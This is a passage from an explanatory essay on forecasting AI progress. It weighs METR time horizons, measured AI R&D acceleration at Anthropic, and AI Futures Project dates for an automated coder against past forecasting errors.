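When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours. These horizons don't measure how long the model itself works, and a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

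METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a revised set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the figure was 109 days. In May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. That horizon would have to double a little over nine times to reach a working year, about 2,000 hours. At 89 days per doubling, that would take about 2.3 years, until the second half of 2028. At four months per doubling, it would take until mid-2029.

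Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo once thought it needed an 80% horizon of three years, but in April 2026 he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were calling the uncertainty about the target one of the method's "huge weaknesses", since possibly no finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster.

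The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, which rest on few attempts for some tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual horizons were much less certain. They would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person's time differs from another's. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

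A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of early progress came from this similarity in difficulty.

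The largest doubts concern the kind of task used to measure the horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, but two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far larger gap at 80% success. Horizons that forecasters infer from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. The two comparisons use different success rates and different estimates of the horizon, so their results don't contradict each other. Both suggest that projecting from benchmark tasks will give too early a date for when AI can do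 ordinary work.

METR responded in part by changing its tests. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are longer, and some call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such judgment is harder to train than mathematics or code, because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

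### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on scores from many benchmarks rather than human completion times. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability level and each benchmark a difficulty level, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. A new model can then be placed on the scale even if it was never tested on the older benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well different curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of progress, and traced the acceleration to reasoning models.

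Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. METR used this version in an 11-week investigation at the company, ending in late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

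The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that reasonable alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument hard to defend.

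Readers can't check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which the company said could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. That judgment carries some weight because METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it is weaker than evidence that others can examine.

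A small experiment gives limited independent support. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the pilot covered only one task, which had an obvious measure of success. It also compared Fable 5 only with an older model, so it didn't measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

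To double the overall pace of progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, methods have to contribute three to double the total from two to four. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the output requires 3² = 9 times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine, which she then raises to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic employees informally estimated their own speed-up at a factor of about 12.

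The agreement between ten and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra stresses that the calculation is very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. If overall progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the same reasoning would imply that much less help from AI was needed.

### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project's August post gives a simple way to turn such a speed-up into a forecast. It projects the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of one means that AI doesn't help. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess over one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a speed-up of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂(19)), or 21 months. This puts the automated coder in May 2028.

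The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of an earlier METR study, as roughly the smallest plausible speed-up. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030, while starting from 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, gives early autumn 2027.

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of the measured excess to AI gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They then tried several methods of forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

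| What they projected | Arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment in choosing research, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

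The five methods agree to within 18 months, but this is less reassuring than it looks because they are far from independent. They draw largely on data about one company, Anthropic, and much of that data comes from its own staff. If the recent acceleration there turns out to be partly temporary, most of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

The group's August model had also done badly, since even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues took this mainly as a reason to expect faster progress, but it is also a reason to trust the model less and to ask whether the measurement is too high. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had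 disagreed with Patel about learning on the job, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Lifland and colleagues wrote their post quickly and acknowledge that the modeling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The November forecast returned the group to its original estimate. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. But by the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected even fully automated coding to take years longer.

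| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The scenario described the course of events its authors considered most likely. Their median forecasts were later, so the shift from 2027 to 2029 was partly a change in what they were reporting. The earlier dates since then do reflect new evidence. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to 75% in July and to between 70 and 90% in August.

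People who respond to evidence can be expected to revise their forecasts often, but frequent revisions also show how much the forecasts depend on a few recent data points. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years in eight months. The 2027 date will probably move again, and it could move in either direction.

### How past forecasts have done

A different problem with the survey forecasts is that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress, according to Todd's October 2026 review of the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders, the main exception, were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading "six months" from them as six to 18 months.

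| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
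| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When LEAP's spring survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours. The same experts gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or about four months at the pace since 2024. The measurements up to then showed no sign of a sharp slowdown, though the experts may have had good reasons to expect one.

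These misses don't show that the forecasters' date for AGI is decades too late. Most of them concern benchmarks and revenue, and the benchmarks use problems with checkable answers, where training works best. Forecasters did well at predicting how much AI would change the economy, a question closer to LEAP's definition of AGI. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there have been none. Todd's sample is also small. Of the five formal forecasts, three were inside the predicted range and two were far too slow. One unexpected burst of progress could have caused most of the misses, so they can't be treated as independent. A forecaster who was too slow for 18 months has reason to expect AGI sooner, but the record doesn't show how much sooner.

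### Where an easy mistake would enter

None of these methods directly measures performance on simple questions such as counting mugs. METR's time horizons come from software tasks, and its curve assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so it can't represent a model that fails 2% of even the shortest ones. Careless mistakes can still affect the result by flattening the curve. If the slope β falls from 1 to 0.5, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of one hour instead of four. A forecast based on the 80% horizon therefore somewhat reflects careless mistakes, while one based on the 50% horizon barely does.

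Easy questions would affect the capabilities index even less. A test of them would be one benchmark among many, and it would stop distinguishing the leading models once they all had nearly full marks.

Measuring how much AI speeds up research is a more sensible way to account for mistakes, because it counts the time they take up. Suppose a researcher needs 100 hours to do a set of analyses by hand and only five with AI, but has to spend another 20 checking for errors. The speed-up is 100/25, or four. If the AI were reliable enough to need no checking, the speed-up would be 20, the level Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder. As with the misread receipts, the extra time is needed because no one knows where the mistakes are. If a program can find them automatically, as it often can in software, they hardly reduce the speed-up.

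Such rare mistakes matter for forecasts about jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard the organization expects of an employee. Even a very capable system may not be able to replace people in every occupation until it becomes more reliable, which is a reason to forecast later dates than the benchmarks suggest.

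The AI Futures Project bases its forecast of the same milestone on a different argument. If AI first becomes good enough to take over AI research, it can then work on its own remaining weaknesses, including poor vision. Failures such as miscounting mugs would delay this only if they slowed the research, which mostly involves code, text and numbers. On this view, forecasters can largely ignore simple visual failures.

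Failures of judgment are harder to ignore. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some that no public model it had previously tested had solved. The model solved some of those, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A researcher who optimizes the wrong measure can waste a month of experiments even if the code has no errors, and no automatic check will catch the mistake.
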